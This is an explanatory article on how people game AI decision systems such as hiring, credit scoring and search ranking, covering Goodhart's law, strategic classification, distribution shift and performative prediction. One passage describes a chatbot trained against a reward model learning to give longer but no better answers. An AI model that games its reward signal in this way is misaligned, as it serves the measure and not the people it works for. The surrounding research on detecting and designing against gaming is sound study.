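# How competitors and users game AI systems through ordinary channels

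## What gaming an AI system means

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to rank web pages, shortlist job applicants, score borrowers and trade on markets. People assessed by these systems learn or guess which inputs lead to better decisions, and they adjust what they submit. This adjustment is gaming when it changes a system's input to get a better decision without changing the quality the system is meant to assess.

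Suppose a company hires data analysts and trains a model on its records to choose whom to interview. Of every 1,000 people in the records, 200 had put a link to a portfolio of projects on their résumé, and 160 of those 200 became good analysts. Of the 800 without a portfolio, 240 did. The model learns to favour the link, and the first shortlists are strong. Then applicants find out that the link helps. The next 1,000 applicants are as able as the last, but 300 of the people who would once have sent no portfolio now copy one from an online tutorial. Good and weak analysts copy at the same rate, so 90 of the 300 are good. The company now receives 500 résumés with the link, and 250 of them come from good analysts. The model has not changed, but the share of good analysts among applicants with the link has fallen from 80% to 50%.

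The portfolio link is a proxy, a measurable signal that a system relies on in place of the quality its owner cares about. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) lists some familiar proxies, such as clicks for what readers like, test scores for good teaching and arrests for crime. The outcome that a model learns to predict can also be a proxy. The paper describes research by Mullainathan and Obermeyer on a model that seemed to predict strokes from medical records but mostly identified people who used health care a lot, because the records showed a stroke only if the patient had seen a doctor and been diagnosed.

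The mix of résumés and their outcomes in the company's old records is the model's training distribution. An ordinary channel is a way for any user to give a system input, such as uploading a résumé through the company's careers page, publishing a web page, or placing an order on an exchange.

Economists call the company's problem Goodhart's law. It holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control or, in the popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Charles Goodhart coined it while he was an adviser at the Bank of England. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first reference to *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper he gave at its conference in Sydney in July 1975. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls the law as a jocular footnote.

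The joke drew on a failure in Goodhart's own work. He had helped to estimate how much money people in Britain would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for lifting direct limits on bank lending in 1971. Within a couple of years, the estimate for broad money, which counts interest-bearing deposits, had broken down. Critics blamed lax monetary policy. Goodhart attributed much of the failure to banks that were newly free to compete. They raised deposit rates so far that some borrowers could take out a loan and deposit the money straight away, arguably at a profit. He also noticed that in other countries, the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. Manheim and Garrabrant have since divided Goodhart's law into four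 mechanisms.

### Gaming and improvement

An applicant who spends six months on real projects gets the same résumé link as the copyist, but also becomes a better analyst. This is improvement, a response to a decision rule that raises the quality being judged. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) contrasts a student who studies more with one who switches schools to get a better class rank. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) counts cosmetic résumé edits and the opening of extra credit lines as manipulation. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) describes a hypothetical insurer whose model uses both a car's colour and its number of safety features, because both correlate with claims. Fitting more safety features lowers both the premium and the chance of a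 claim, while choosing a different colour may lower only the premium.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, turned this intuition into a definition by asking what causes what. Their example is a software company that favours applicants who have contributed code to open-source projects. If skill leads people to contribute, but contributing teaches them nothing, then applicants who pile up contributions are gaming. If contributing builds skill, the same behaviour is improvement. For a decision rule f and a true quality Y, they measure the effect as

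I(f) = (average Y after people respond to f) − (average Y before)

and say that the rule encourages improvement if I(f) is above zero, and gaming otherwise. Among the would-be analysts, 400 in 1,000 were good before word got round and 400 were good afterwards, so I(f) is zero. Had the 300 new portfolio owners done real projects and become as good as the old ones, 240 of them would be good instead of 90, and I(f) would be 0.15. Since the measure is an average, it can hide a good deal. A rule that pushes a few people to learn a lot and many to cheat still comes out positive.

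Which way people go depends largely on how much effort each option takes. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a Jury, which commits to a decision rule, and a Contestant, who knows the rule and can put effort into altering the input. The Contestant makes the change whose gain most exceeds the effort it takes. This strategic response explains why the company got copies, since copying takes a weekend rather than six months and gets the same result from the model.

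A proxy does not always invite gaming. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which a rule uses only a feature that has no effect on quality, yet people still improve, because changing that feature together with a real cause of quality is easier than changing it alone. An exam is perhaps an everyday example, since the mark itself has no effect on what students know, but for many of them the easiest way to raise it is to study. Incentives that look sound can also fail. Miller and colleagues cite evidence, for example, that rewarding workers for punctuality does not raise productivity. They also prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is as hard as discovering the causal structure behind the data, so an employer will often not know whether it is rewarding improvement or gaming.

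Calling something "gaming" also implies a judgement, usually the system operator's. Miller and colleagues acknowledge this and point to Burrell and others, who argue that people can have a legitimate claim to some control over the rule used to judge them. The hiring case gives some reason to agree. Ninety of the 300 copyists were good analysts whom the model had tended to pass over, and copying got them considered. But it also meant that the company lost its means of telling them apart from the other 210.

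### Two kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in p(x), the mix of inputs x, while p(y|x), the chance of each true outcome y given the input, stays the same. In extreme cases, the inputs are unlike anything in the training data, such as a résumé in a language that the data doesn't include. In concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so inputs that look familiar no longer predict the same outcomes.

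Gaming often produces concept shift because it works by imitation. The copyist is trying to look like the successful applicants in the old records, and the better the copy, the less there is to see. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, work out the arithmetic for features that have no effect on the outcome. People who change such a feature keep the outcome they would have had anyway. The meaning of an input is then a weighted average over everyone who now submits it. For the portfolio link, that means 200 original owners at 80% and 300 copyists at 30%:

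(200/500) × 0.8 + (300/500) × 0.3 = 0.5

Collecting more résumés of this kind will not restore the 0.8. If the model cannot distinguish a copied portfolio from an original, the portfolios no longer help it tell their owners apart.

Gaming changes both p(x) and p(y|x) in this example, because portfolios have become more common and less informative. Improvement need not change both. Horowitz and Rosenfeld show that p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same when people change only features that cause the outcome, and those features are independent of the causes missing from the model's inputs. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) also models improvement as a shift in the inputs that leaves the relation between inputs and outcomes fixed. If the 300 had done real projects, the company would have 500 résumés with the link, and 400 of them would come from good analysts,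 which is still four in five.

So the company could receive the same résumés in either case. The share with a portfolio rises from 20% to 50% whether the newcomers copied or learned. A monitor that tracks that share would flag both cases, while one that looks for odd individual résumés would flag neither. The company can tell the cases apart only by how the new analysts perform, which it learns months later and only for the people it hired.

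Research on monitoring has the same limitation. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) reports that without outcome labels, a method can detect only drift that alters the inputs. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) examines how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions, and finds that this does not reveal concept shift either.

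*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer detector for models that make predictions from tables of data. For each new batch of inputs, the detector briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict the model's original predictions on the batch while staying correct on a small set of labelled examples. If the model can easily do both, the batch is probably unfamiliar. Across 14 datasets, the detector matched or beat 15 existing methods at catching harmful shifts in the inputs. But it doesn't use the true outcomes for the new batch, and it defines a normal batch only by its inputs. It therefore can't detect a change in what the inputs mean if the mix of inputs stays the same.

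Car insurance is an example from outside the laboratory. Some insurers monitor drivers for a limited period to set a price. Kühne and colleagues cite a study which found that drivers changed their behaviour during that period and made the predictions worse. A careless driver who is careful only while monitored looks the same to the insurer as one who is always careful.

Some gaming does involve strange inputs, though what counts as strange depends on what the software measures. Thomas and Uminsky describe essay-grading programs, used in at least 22 US states when they wrote, that gave good scores to computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words. A teacher would have noticed the gibberish immediately, but the programs mainly measured features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling, and on those it resembled good writing.

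Concept shift can also occur without anyone gaming the system. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows that introducing a predictor into a decision can change outcomes even when the inputs stay the same. For instance, if caseworkers give extra help to the families a model flags, fewer of those families will come to harm, and the model's warnings will look wrong.

### Intrusion, tampering and the law

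Gaming an AI system requires only the access that other users have. Someone who breaks into the company's server to change a score, steals the model or other applicants' records, or inserts false records into the training data has bypassed the ordinary channel. Security tools such as access controls, encryption and logs can help against these attacks, but they don't stop an applicant from submitting a copied portfolio through the upload form, the channel the company provides for portfolios.

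Gaming is least clearly separated from tampering. A person who games a system usually wants a favorable decision from it as it stands, whereas a person who tampers with its training wants to change it. But many operators retrain their systems on data collected during use, so gamed inputs end up in the next version even when nobody intended that. Someone who publishes web pages in the hope that a developer will train on them is doing a bit of both.

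Some uses of an open channel are legal and others are not. Most search engine optimization (SEO), which means editing pages and links to rank higher in search results, is legal. Search companies publish advice on how to do it, though they demote sites that break their rules. Hidden text in a résumé, which software extracts but a human reader cannot see, usually breaks an employer's or a job site's rules rather than criminal law. Spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel so that others misread supply or demand, is illegal in the major markets. Each spoofing order looks like any other, since traders routinely cancel honest orders too, but the intent behind it makes it illegal.

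### Who games, and what they know

Much gaming happens between rivals who compete every day, such as two shops that want the same place at the top of the search results, or two trading firms whose programs read each other's orders. Users such as job applicants and borrowers are mostly trying to pass a screening, and may face a given system only once or twice. Other people game systems for a living, including SEO agencies, résumé writers and the sellers in what Thomas and Uminsky describe as entire marketplaces for fake reviews and fake followers. These intermediaries are more important than their share of the people involved would imply, because they see many cases. A résumé service with a thousand clients can compare who got interviews, while a single applicant learns little from one rejection.

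Theorists have mostly assumed that all these people know the rule. In Hardt and colleagues' game, the Contestant sees the Jury's classifier before choosing a move. Podimata defends this assumption as a way to study the worst case but calls it far from reality, since people seldom have full information about the rules used to judge them.

People often don't need inside knowledge of a system to game it. The driver in the example from Kühne and colleagues can get a quote from the insurer's website, change one answer and get another. When a system doesn't respond that quickly, people infer the rule from published guidelines, the experience of others who got through, and rumour. The applicants with copied portfolios only needed to know that a portfolio helped. Rumour is sometimes wrong, and people then waste time on changes that don't affect the result.

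## Why a signal stops predicting once it is rewarded

Copying ruined the portfolio link as a signal, but a proxy can also fail when nobody cheats. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In the paper's set-up, a regulator (such as an employer or a school) cares about a goal G but can't act on it directly, so the regulator relies on a metric M and accepts only the cases where M reaches some cut-off.

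### Four ways a proxy fails

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If M is G plus random error, a very high score usually means both a high G and a lucky error, so the top scorers are on average less good than their scores suggest. If skill and luck both follow a bell curve and vary equally, the best guess is that a candidate who scores 10 points above average is only 5 points above average in skill. Every imperfect metric has this problem, but it is fairly benign. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. It calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since the regulator can use Bayesian statistics to work out how far to mark down a high score.

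Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches values at which the signal no longer predicts the outcome as it did before. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits. Damage predictions based on these readings will be good on ordinary days but bad in a hurricane. A simplified formula can fail in the same way, because the terms it omits may hardly matter in the middle of the range but dominate at its edge.

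Causal Goodhart results from the regulator's own intervention. For example, a teacher who raises every student's marks changes the metric without teaching them anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a version that could arise in training chatbots. If informative answers tend to be both better and longer, a model that learns to score answers may reward length, and training against its scores will then produce longer answers that are no better.

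In adversarial Goodhart, other people with their own goals break the relationship between a signal and what it predicts. The usual example is a story, possibly a legend, that the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

Gaming is adversarial by definition, but Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the adversary causes the failure through the other three mechanisms. In the hiring example, the main mechanism is causal. Applicants introduced a second cause of portfolio links, copying, that was absent from the old records. Copying also makes the regressional problem worse, since a portfolio now depends more on things unrelated to ability. The gibberish essays that fooled grading programs probably worked through the extremal mechanism, by using so many sophisticated words that vocabulary no longer indicated good writing.

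*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online reply to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful, and that regressional Goodhart doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. Both objections are reasonable. Goodhart's banks were responding to a policy, whereas regressional Goodhart can occur when nothing responds to the measure, as when teams draft basketball players by height.

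### When selecting harder stops helping

Even when a metric's errors are only noise and better candidates score higher on average, it is not always safe to keep raising the cut-off. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that this depends on how often the metric is wrong by a very large amount. The paper defines the metric as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the gap between the two, and assumes at first that ξ is independent of G. It then examines how G changes among the top fraction α of cases by M as α shrinks.

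The outcome depends on the tail of the gap's distribution, meaning how quickly large gaps become rare. Huge gaps almost never occur under a normal distribution, which has a thin tail, but under a power law, which has a thick one, they are uncommon but still occur.

When the goal and the gap are both normally distributed, the problem is mild. The correlation between M and G among the top cases goes to zero, but extremely slowly. If ε is the standard deviation of the gap divided by that of the goal, selection stays roughly safe as long as the selected fraction α is above exp(−1/(2ε²)). If the gap varies a fifth as much as the goal, this threshold is about four cases in a million.

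When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the gap follows an exponential distribution, whose tail is somewhat thicker, the average goal rises with the cut-off and then stays flat, so selecting harder stops helping. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law.

In the strong version, stricter selection does harm, which can happen when the gap follows a power law. Suppose the cut-off is 10, the goal G again lies between 0 and 1, and gaps above any large value exceed it by half that value on average. Candidates with G = 1 need a gap of at least 9 to pass, and those who pass score 9 + 4.5 + 1 = 14.5 on average. Candidates with G = 0 need a gap of at least 10, and those who pass score 15 on average. So among the candidates who pass, the worse ones have higher scores on average.

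As the cut-off rises in this setting, the average value of the goal first goes up, then drops sharply, and ends where it would have been without any selection. It doesn't fall below that level, because a better candidate always needs less luck to pass, so the harm is only relative to a lower cut-off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with such gaps, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation between metric and goal. At a correlation of 0.9, that fraction is about half of all candidates, and at 0.99 it is 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, which few real proxies reach.

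The goal can have a thick tail too. If its tail is thicker than the gap's, an extreme score mostly reflects real merit, so the metric is an excellent guide at the top. If the gap's tail is much thicker, the metric is misleading at the top.

Selecting on a metric can have much worse results when the gap between the metric and the goal depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the gap averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thicker where the goal is worse. Selecting more and more strictly on the metric then lowers the average value of the goal without limit.

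*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines dependence between the goal and the gap. If the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the gap, the correlation at the top still vanishes, but the goal keeps rising whatever their covariance. The paper calls this case benign. In its other case, the goal is thin-tailed and the gap is thick-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is small. Selection then pushes the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the gap's tail is lighter, so tail thickness alone is no longer enough to predict how bad the damage will be.

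Gaming probably creates this harmful kind of dependence, because people who would pass anyway have less reason to inflate their scores. The tail will depend on how much it costs to inflate a score. An applicant who has to pay for every extra point will soon stop, while a seller who can buy fake reviews by the thousand may not. Neither paper tests this on real cases of gaming.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang ran a small simulation of a user whose stated preferences drift towards whatever a recommendation algorithm has shown them. The metric used to rate the algorithms underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the metric correlated strongly with the goal (0.8), yet the algorithm that did best on the metric scored only 986 on the goal, when the highest score available was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present this result as suggestive, not as compelling evidence about practice.

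### A model of people who respond to a rule

The tail results take the gap as given. Strategic classification, the model that Hardt and colleagues introduced, treats it as something people choose. In a simple version, the game has three steps:

1. The institution publishes a rule f, where f is 1 for inputs it accepts and 0 for inputs it rejects.
2. A person whose original input is x can present x' instead, at a cost c(x, x'). They choose the x' that maximises f(x') − c(x, x').
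3. The institution applies the rule to x'. The decision is correct if it matches what the person deserved at x.

People therefore change their input only if the rule would otherwise reject them and the cheapest acceptable input costs less than acceptance is worth. Hardt and colleagues value acceptance at 1 and rejection at −1, so in their model acceptance is worth a cost of up to 2. The institution moves first, so it can work out these responses in advance and choose the rule that will be most accurate after people react. Economists call this a Stackelberg game.

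Hardt and colleagues illustrate the problem with school admissions. Studies have found that the number of books in a child's home predicts success at school, so an admissions model could use it. But books are cheap, and parents who know the rule can fill an attic with unread ones. In this example each input has a price, and the cost of moving from 50 books to 100 is the price of the extra 50. Hardt and colleagues call such costs separable.

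Separable costs make the institution's task easy. People can switch for free between inputs with the same cost, so any rule has the same effect as one that accepts every input above a certain cost. The institution only needs to find the best cut-off, and Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to the highest possible accuracy. For costs in general, they prove that even getting near the highest accuracy is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is wrong.

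Separable costs, the easy case, may be unrealistic. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that they make moving between any two inputs free in at least one direction. For example, an applicant with an expensive degree and no experience could exchange the degree for several years of cheaper experience at no cost, which nobody can actually do.

Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They made assumptions about how much a spammer would lose by changing a message in different ways. Removing a link to malware, for instance, loses the spammer a lot because the message is then useless. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the assumed losses were partly wrong. Because the researchers used real spam but simulated the gaming, the test shows that the method tolerates errors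 in the model, but doesn't show that spammers behave as the model predicts.

### What a higher cut-off costs

An example shows what the institution gains by anticipating gaming, and who loses. Suppose people's quality q is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the institution wants to pass everyone with q of at least 0.6. It sees only a score, which equals q unless the person inflates it. A person gains 1 by passing and loses 5 for each unit of inflation, so nobody inflates their score by more than 0.2.

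With a cut-off of 0.6, everyone from 0.4 upwards gets in. Out of 1,000 people, the institution admits 600, and 200 of them don't qualify. With a cut-off of 0.8, it admits exactly the right 400, but the 200 people between 0.6 and 0.8 must inflate their scores to get in, even though they qualify. On average, this uses up half of what passing is worth to them. Raising the cut-off leaves the total burden of gaming unchanged but shifts it from unqualified people to qualified ones.

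*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls this the social burden: the least a qualified person would have to spend to pass, averaged over all qualified people. At a cut-off of 0.8, half of the qualified people need to spend 0.5 on average and the rest nothing, so the burden is 0.25. The table gives the figures for other cut-offs. The first three columns of results assume that everyone can game the signal.

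| Cut-off | Lowest q admitted | Error | Social burden | Error if only half can game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 20% | 0 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 10% | 0.06 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0% | 0.25 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 10% | 0.56 | 20% |

Milli and colleagues prove that the trade-off holds generally, provided that better inputs take more effort to reach and worse ones take none. Any rule that is more accurate than the naive one, which ignores gaming, also puts a higher burden on qualified people. They criticise earlier work for considering only the institution's side, and argue that the best cut-off will often lie between the extremes. In the example, raising the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.7 removes half of the error for a quarter of the maximum burden, and removing the other half adds three times as much burden. An aid agency after a disaster might well stop at 0.7, since the people it most wants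 to reach are those who would find it hardest to prove their need.

The measure includes costs that people would never actually incur, such as the 1.25 that someone at 0.65 would need to reach a cut-off of 0.9. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, count only the costs that qualified people do incur. By that measure, cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.9 have the same cost of 0.25, even though the 0.9 cut-off shuts out a quarter of the qualified. The broader definition seems better here because people who give up also lose out.

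The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose each unit of score costs one group 10 instead of 5. At a cut-off of 0.8, that group's burden is 0.5, and its qualified members between 0.6 and 0.7 no longer find it worthwhile to raise their scores. Milli and colleagues prove that when one group's costs are a fixed multiple of another's, raising the cut-off never narrows the difference in burden and generally widens it. They give the example of a company looking for "influencers" on social media, where wealthy people can buy the followers that others have to attract.

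Two groups can face the same cost of raising a score and still bear unequal burdens if one starts with lower scores. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 US credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. When they added an assumed cost per point, the gap in burden widened as the cut-off rose, at every cost they tried. The scores and repayments are real data, but the cost is a guess, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

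The calculation changes again if only half of the people can game and the institution can't tell which half. At a cut-off of 0.6, it wrongly admits the gamers between 0.4 and 0.6, who make up 10% of the population. At 0.8, it makes no mistakes about gamers but wrongly rejects everyone between 0.6 and 0.8 who can't game, which is also 10%. In between, each step up swaps one kind of error for the other:

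½ (0.8 − t) + ½ (t − 0.6) = 0.1

for any cut-off t from 0.6 to 0.8. Outside that range the error is larger. So no cut-off gets it below 10%, and the institution can only decide whether to favour unqualified people who game or to turn away qualified people who don't.

One way round this is to stop using a sharp cut-off. Braverman and Garg let the institution publish a probability of acceptance for each score. In the example, suppose the probability rises steadily from 0 at a score of 0.5 to 1 at a score of 0.7. An extra 0.1 of score then adds 0.5 to the chance of passing and costs 0.5, so nobody gains from inflating their score. The error is 5%, half that of the best cut-off, and no one spends anything. But two people with the same score can now get different decisions. Podimata notes in her survey that such rules may be necessary for the best accuracy and can be legally problematic.

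### How people actually respond

This assumes that the institution knows what gaming costs. If a new tool halves the cost to 2.5 per unit, people can inflate their scores by 0.4, so the cut-off of 0.8 again admits everyone with a true score of at least 0.4 and the error returns to 20%. The institution could raise the cut-off to 1, but this would double the burden on qualified people to 0.5. If the cost falls further and the scale stops at 1, no cut-off will separate the two groups. Podimata describes work by Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld showing that a learner who assumes a single cost has no useful general guarantee unless that assumption is exactly right. The Rosenfelds propose preparing for the worst case within a range of costs instead.

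The model also assumes that people respond perfectly. Milli and colleagues doubt this, and mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Since such knowledge spreads gradually, they suggest raising the cut-off gradually too.

Mistakes by the people who game don't necessarily help the institution. Suppose everyone believes the cut-off is 0.05 lower than it is. Under the naive rule, which sets the cut-off at 0.6, people inflate their scores to 0.55 and fail, so the institution admits exactly those who qualify. Under the rule designed to account for gaming, which sets it at 0.8, the qualified people between 0.6 and 0.8 all fall short and the error is 20%.

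*The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for people who misjudge how much weight a rule gives to each feature. Some do too little and miss the cut-off, and others do more than they need to. The institution loses if many qualified people fall short. It can do worse than it would with perfectly rational people even when it knows about the bias and adjusts its rule to account for it.

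To test whether people misjudge weights, Ebrahimi and colleagues surveyed 100 US participants online in September 2024. Participants had to advise a family member on how to spend 10 hours preparing a college application that an AI system would assess. They saw a bar chart of each feature's true weight. Depending on the group, there were two features (a résumé and a cover letter) or four (also an interview and a LinkedIn profile), and the weights were either similar or very different. The first four hours spent on a feature raised its score by 5 points each, the next four by 2.5 points each, and further hours by 1 point each. Participants could work out the best answer in each version.

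| Version | Participants | Found a best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, similar weights | 27 | 21 |
| Four features, similar weights | 25 | 14 |
| Two features, different weights | 24 | 5 |
| Four features, different weights | 24 | 1 |

When the weights differed, participants typically spread their time too evenly. With two features, they gave the more important one 2.13 hours too few on average. With four, the best plan was to spend eight hours on the interview, and participants fell short by 4.11 hours. Eighteen of the 24 put time into the LinkedIn profile, where any time was wasted. Ebrahimi and colleagues think that people may have overestimated its importance or disliked leaving anything untouched. Even when the weights were similar, those who went wrong tended to put too much time into the résumé, which had started with a lower score.

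These people had a complete and truthful explanation of the rule, which real applicants rarely get, so the results are fairly strong evidence against the assumption of a perfect response. But the survey took about five and a half minutes, nothing depended on the answers, and nobody could try again. Résumé services have better incentives and far more practice, so the standard model may describe them better than it describes their clients. Podimata also reports that Jagadeesan and colleagues found standard methods in this field to be brittle when people deviate from the assumed response. They suggest modelling people as responding to a slightly blurred version of the rule.

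### When the response is real improvement

In the three-step game, a person's quality depends only on their original input, so every change counts as gaming. If some of the change is real, a cut-off based on that assumption is stricter than necessary. Suppose that half of any increase in score reflects a real increase in quality. With a cut-off of 0.7, someone who starts at 0.5 raises their score by 0.2 and their quality by 0.1, which brings them to the required 0.6. Everyone who passes now qualifies, and the institution admits 500 people in 1,000 without error. A cut-off of 0.8 also avoids errors, but it admits only 400 and imposes a higher burden.

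*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* proves a more general version of this for rules based on a single score. When a higher score brings a better chance of a good outcome, the most accurate cut-off lies between the naive one and the one designed for pure gaming. The proof assumes that people with the same score have the same chance of a good outcome, however they reached that score. This is plausible if they took a training course but clearly false if they copied a portfolio.

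The cut-off can also affect whether people manipulate their score or improve. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, manipulation takes less effort, but improvement tends to raise the score further, and both have uncertain results. Someone just below the cut-off will usually manipulate, because a small boost is enough. For someone further away, manipulation probably won't be enough, so real improvement can be the better choice. The model predicts that an institution that anticipates these choices will set a stricter cut-off than one that doesn't, and that more people will improve as a result, even if the institution cares only about its own returns.

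To find the right cut-off, an institution would need to know how much money or effort each response takes, who can manage it and how much of it reflects real improvement. It seldom knows this before it publishes a rule. Many institutions instead retrain their models on whatever people submit, and people then respond to the new version.

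## What retraining does when people keep adapting

Retraining means fitting a model again on data gathered while its previous version was in use. When people respond to the model, each new version changes the data the next one learns from, and it isn't obvious that this loop ever ends. *Performative Prediction*, by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), gives conditions under which it does. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

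### Stable points and best models

Perdomo and colleagues use a distribution map, D(θ), to describe how people respond to a model. Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and D(θ) is the mix of inputs and outcomes that appears once the model is in use. For gaming, they construct D(θ) by replacing each person's original input with that person's strategic response and leaving the outcome unchanged.

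The performative risk of a model is its average loss, or error, on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

This is hard to minimise because a change in θ alters both the predictions and the cases. Retraining, which the paper formalises as repeated risk minimization, ignores the effect on the cases. Each round takes the data from the current model, θₜ, as given and picks the model that fits them best:

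θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θₜ)

A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged. The optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. In gaming, the optimum is the rule the Jury would choose in Hardt and colleagues' game.

Repeated retraining can settle on a model that isn't the best one, as an example with a biased coin shows. Before each flip, a forecaster sees a signal X, which is +1 or −1, and gives the chance of heads as 0.5 + θX. The true chance depends on the signal and, slightly, on the forecast itself. It is 0.5 + μX + εθX, with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. A forecaster who ignores the feedback uses θ = 0.200. Refitting on the resulting flips gives 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.220, then 0.222, and θ settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.222. The best θ, taking into account the forecast's effect on the coin, is μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.250.

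| Model | θ | Forecast when X = +1 | True chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static fit | 0.200 | 70.0% | 72.0% | 0.2020 |
| Stable point | 0.222 | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0.2006 |
| Optimum | 0.250 | 75.0% | 72.5% | 0.2000 |

The stable forecast is exactly right about the coin it produces. The optimal forecast is slightly overconfident, but its overall error is lower because it makes the coin more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning, which fits the model to the data, from steering, which makes outcomes easier to predict. Retraining reduces error only through learning. The survey compares stable points to echo chambers, since the data collected there give no reason to change the model. An operator can test whether a model is stable by refitting it, but refitting can't show whether the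 model is optimal, because data gathered under one model generally don't reveal how people would respond to another.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point under three assumptions, one about people and two about the loss.

If the parameters change by a small amount, people's responses must shift the data by no more than ε times that amount. The paper measures the shift as the average distance the cases would have to move to turn the old data into the new.

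The loss must be strongly convex, meaning it rises at least as steeply as a bowl of some curvature γ as the parameters move away from the best fit. One model then always fits the data clearly better than the rest.

The loss must also be smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most β times any change in the parameters or the data. A slight shift in the data therefore never requires a large correction.

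If εβ/γ is below 1, each round shrinks the distance to the stable point to at most εβ/γ times its previous value. Each correction moves the data, which then requires another, smaller correction. In the coin example, the distance shrinks tenfold each round. Retraining fully converges only in the limit, so in practice operators stop once the updates are small enough, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes.

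The guarantee fails if any assumption is dropped. Without strong convexity, retraining can flip between two extreme models forever, however weakly people respond. In the paper's example, the loss is proportional to yθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and an outcome y equal to εθ. Retraining sets θ to −1 when it is positive and to 1 when it is negative. Retraining can also fail to converge if the loss isn't smooth or if ε is at least γ/β. When the response is weak and the loss is strongly convex, any stable point lies close to the optimum, within 2Lε/γ of it, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data.

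Perdomo and colleagues also simulated gaming with data on 18,357 borrowers. The borrowers could adjust three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, but doing so didn't change whether they repaid. Retraining settled within a few rounds when adjustments were small and never settled when they were large. A version that moves the model only part of the way each round also settled for small adjustments, even though none of the settings met the condition in its theorem. The conditions are therefore stricter than some real data require. But the borrowers' behaviour was simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly real borrowers respond.

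Retraining faces a more serious difficulty when people respond abruptly. Suppose that in the hiring example, people copy a portfolio only if the model rates applicants with a link more than 30 percentage points above those without. The original records show 80% for applicants with a link and 30% for those without, so 300 people copy. The next data show 50% and 30%, so the retrained model gives the link less weight and nobody copies. The figure for applicants with a link then returns to 80%, and the cycle restarts. No stable model exists here, because people respond to every model in a way that makes a different one fit better.

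Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, note that such jumps are common wherever an institution acts on a cut-off. They mention schools in Wisconsin, where students get extra help if their predicted score is below a cut-off, and their chances of graduating change abruptly at that point. Even when the response is smooth, finding a single stable model can be PPAD-hard if the response is strong. Experts know of no efficient general method for solving PPAD-hard problems and doubt that one exists.

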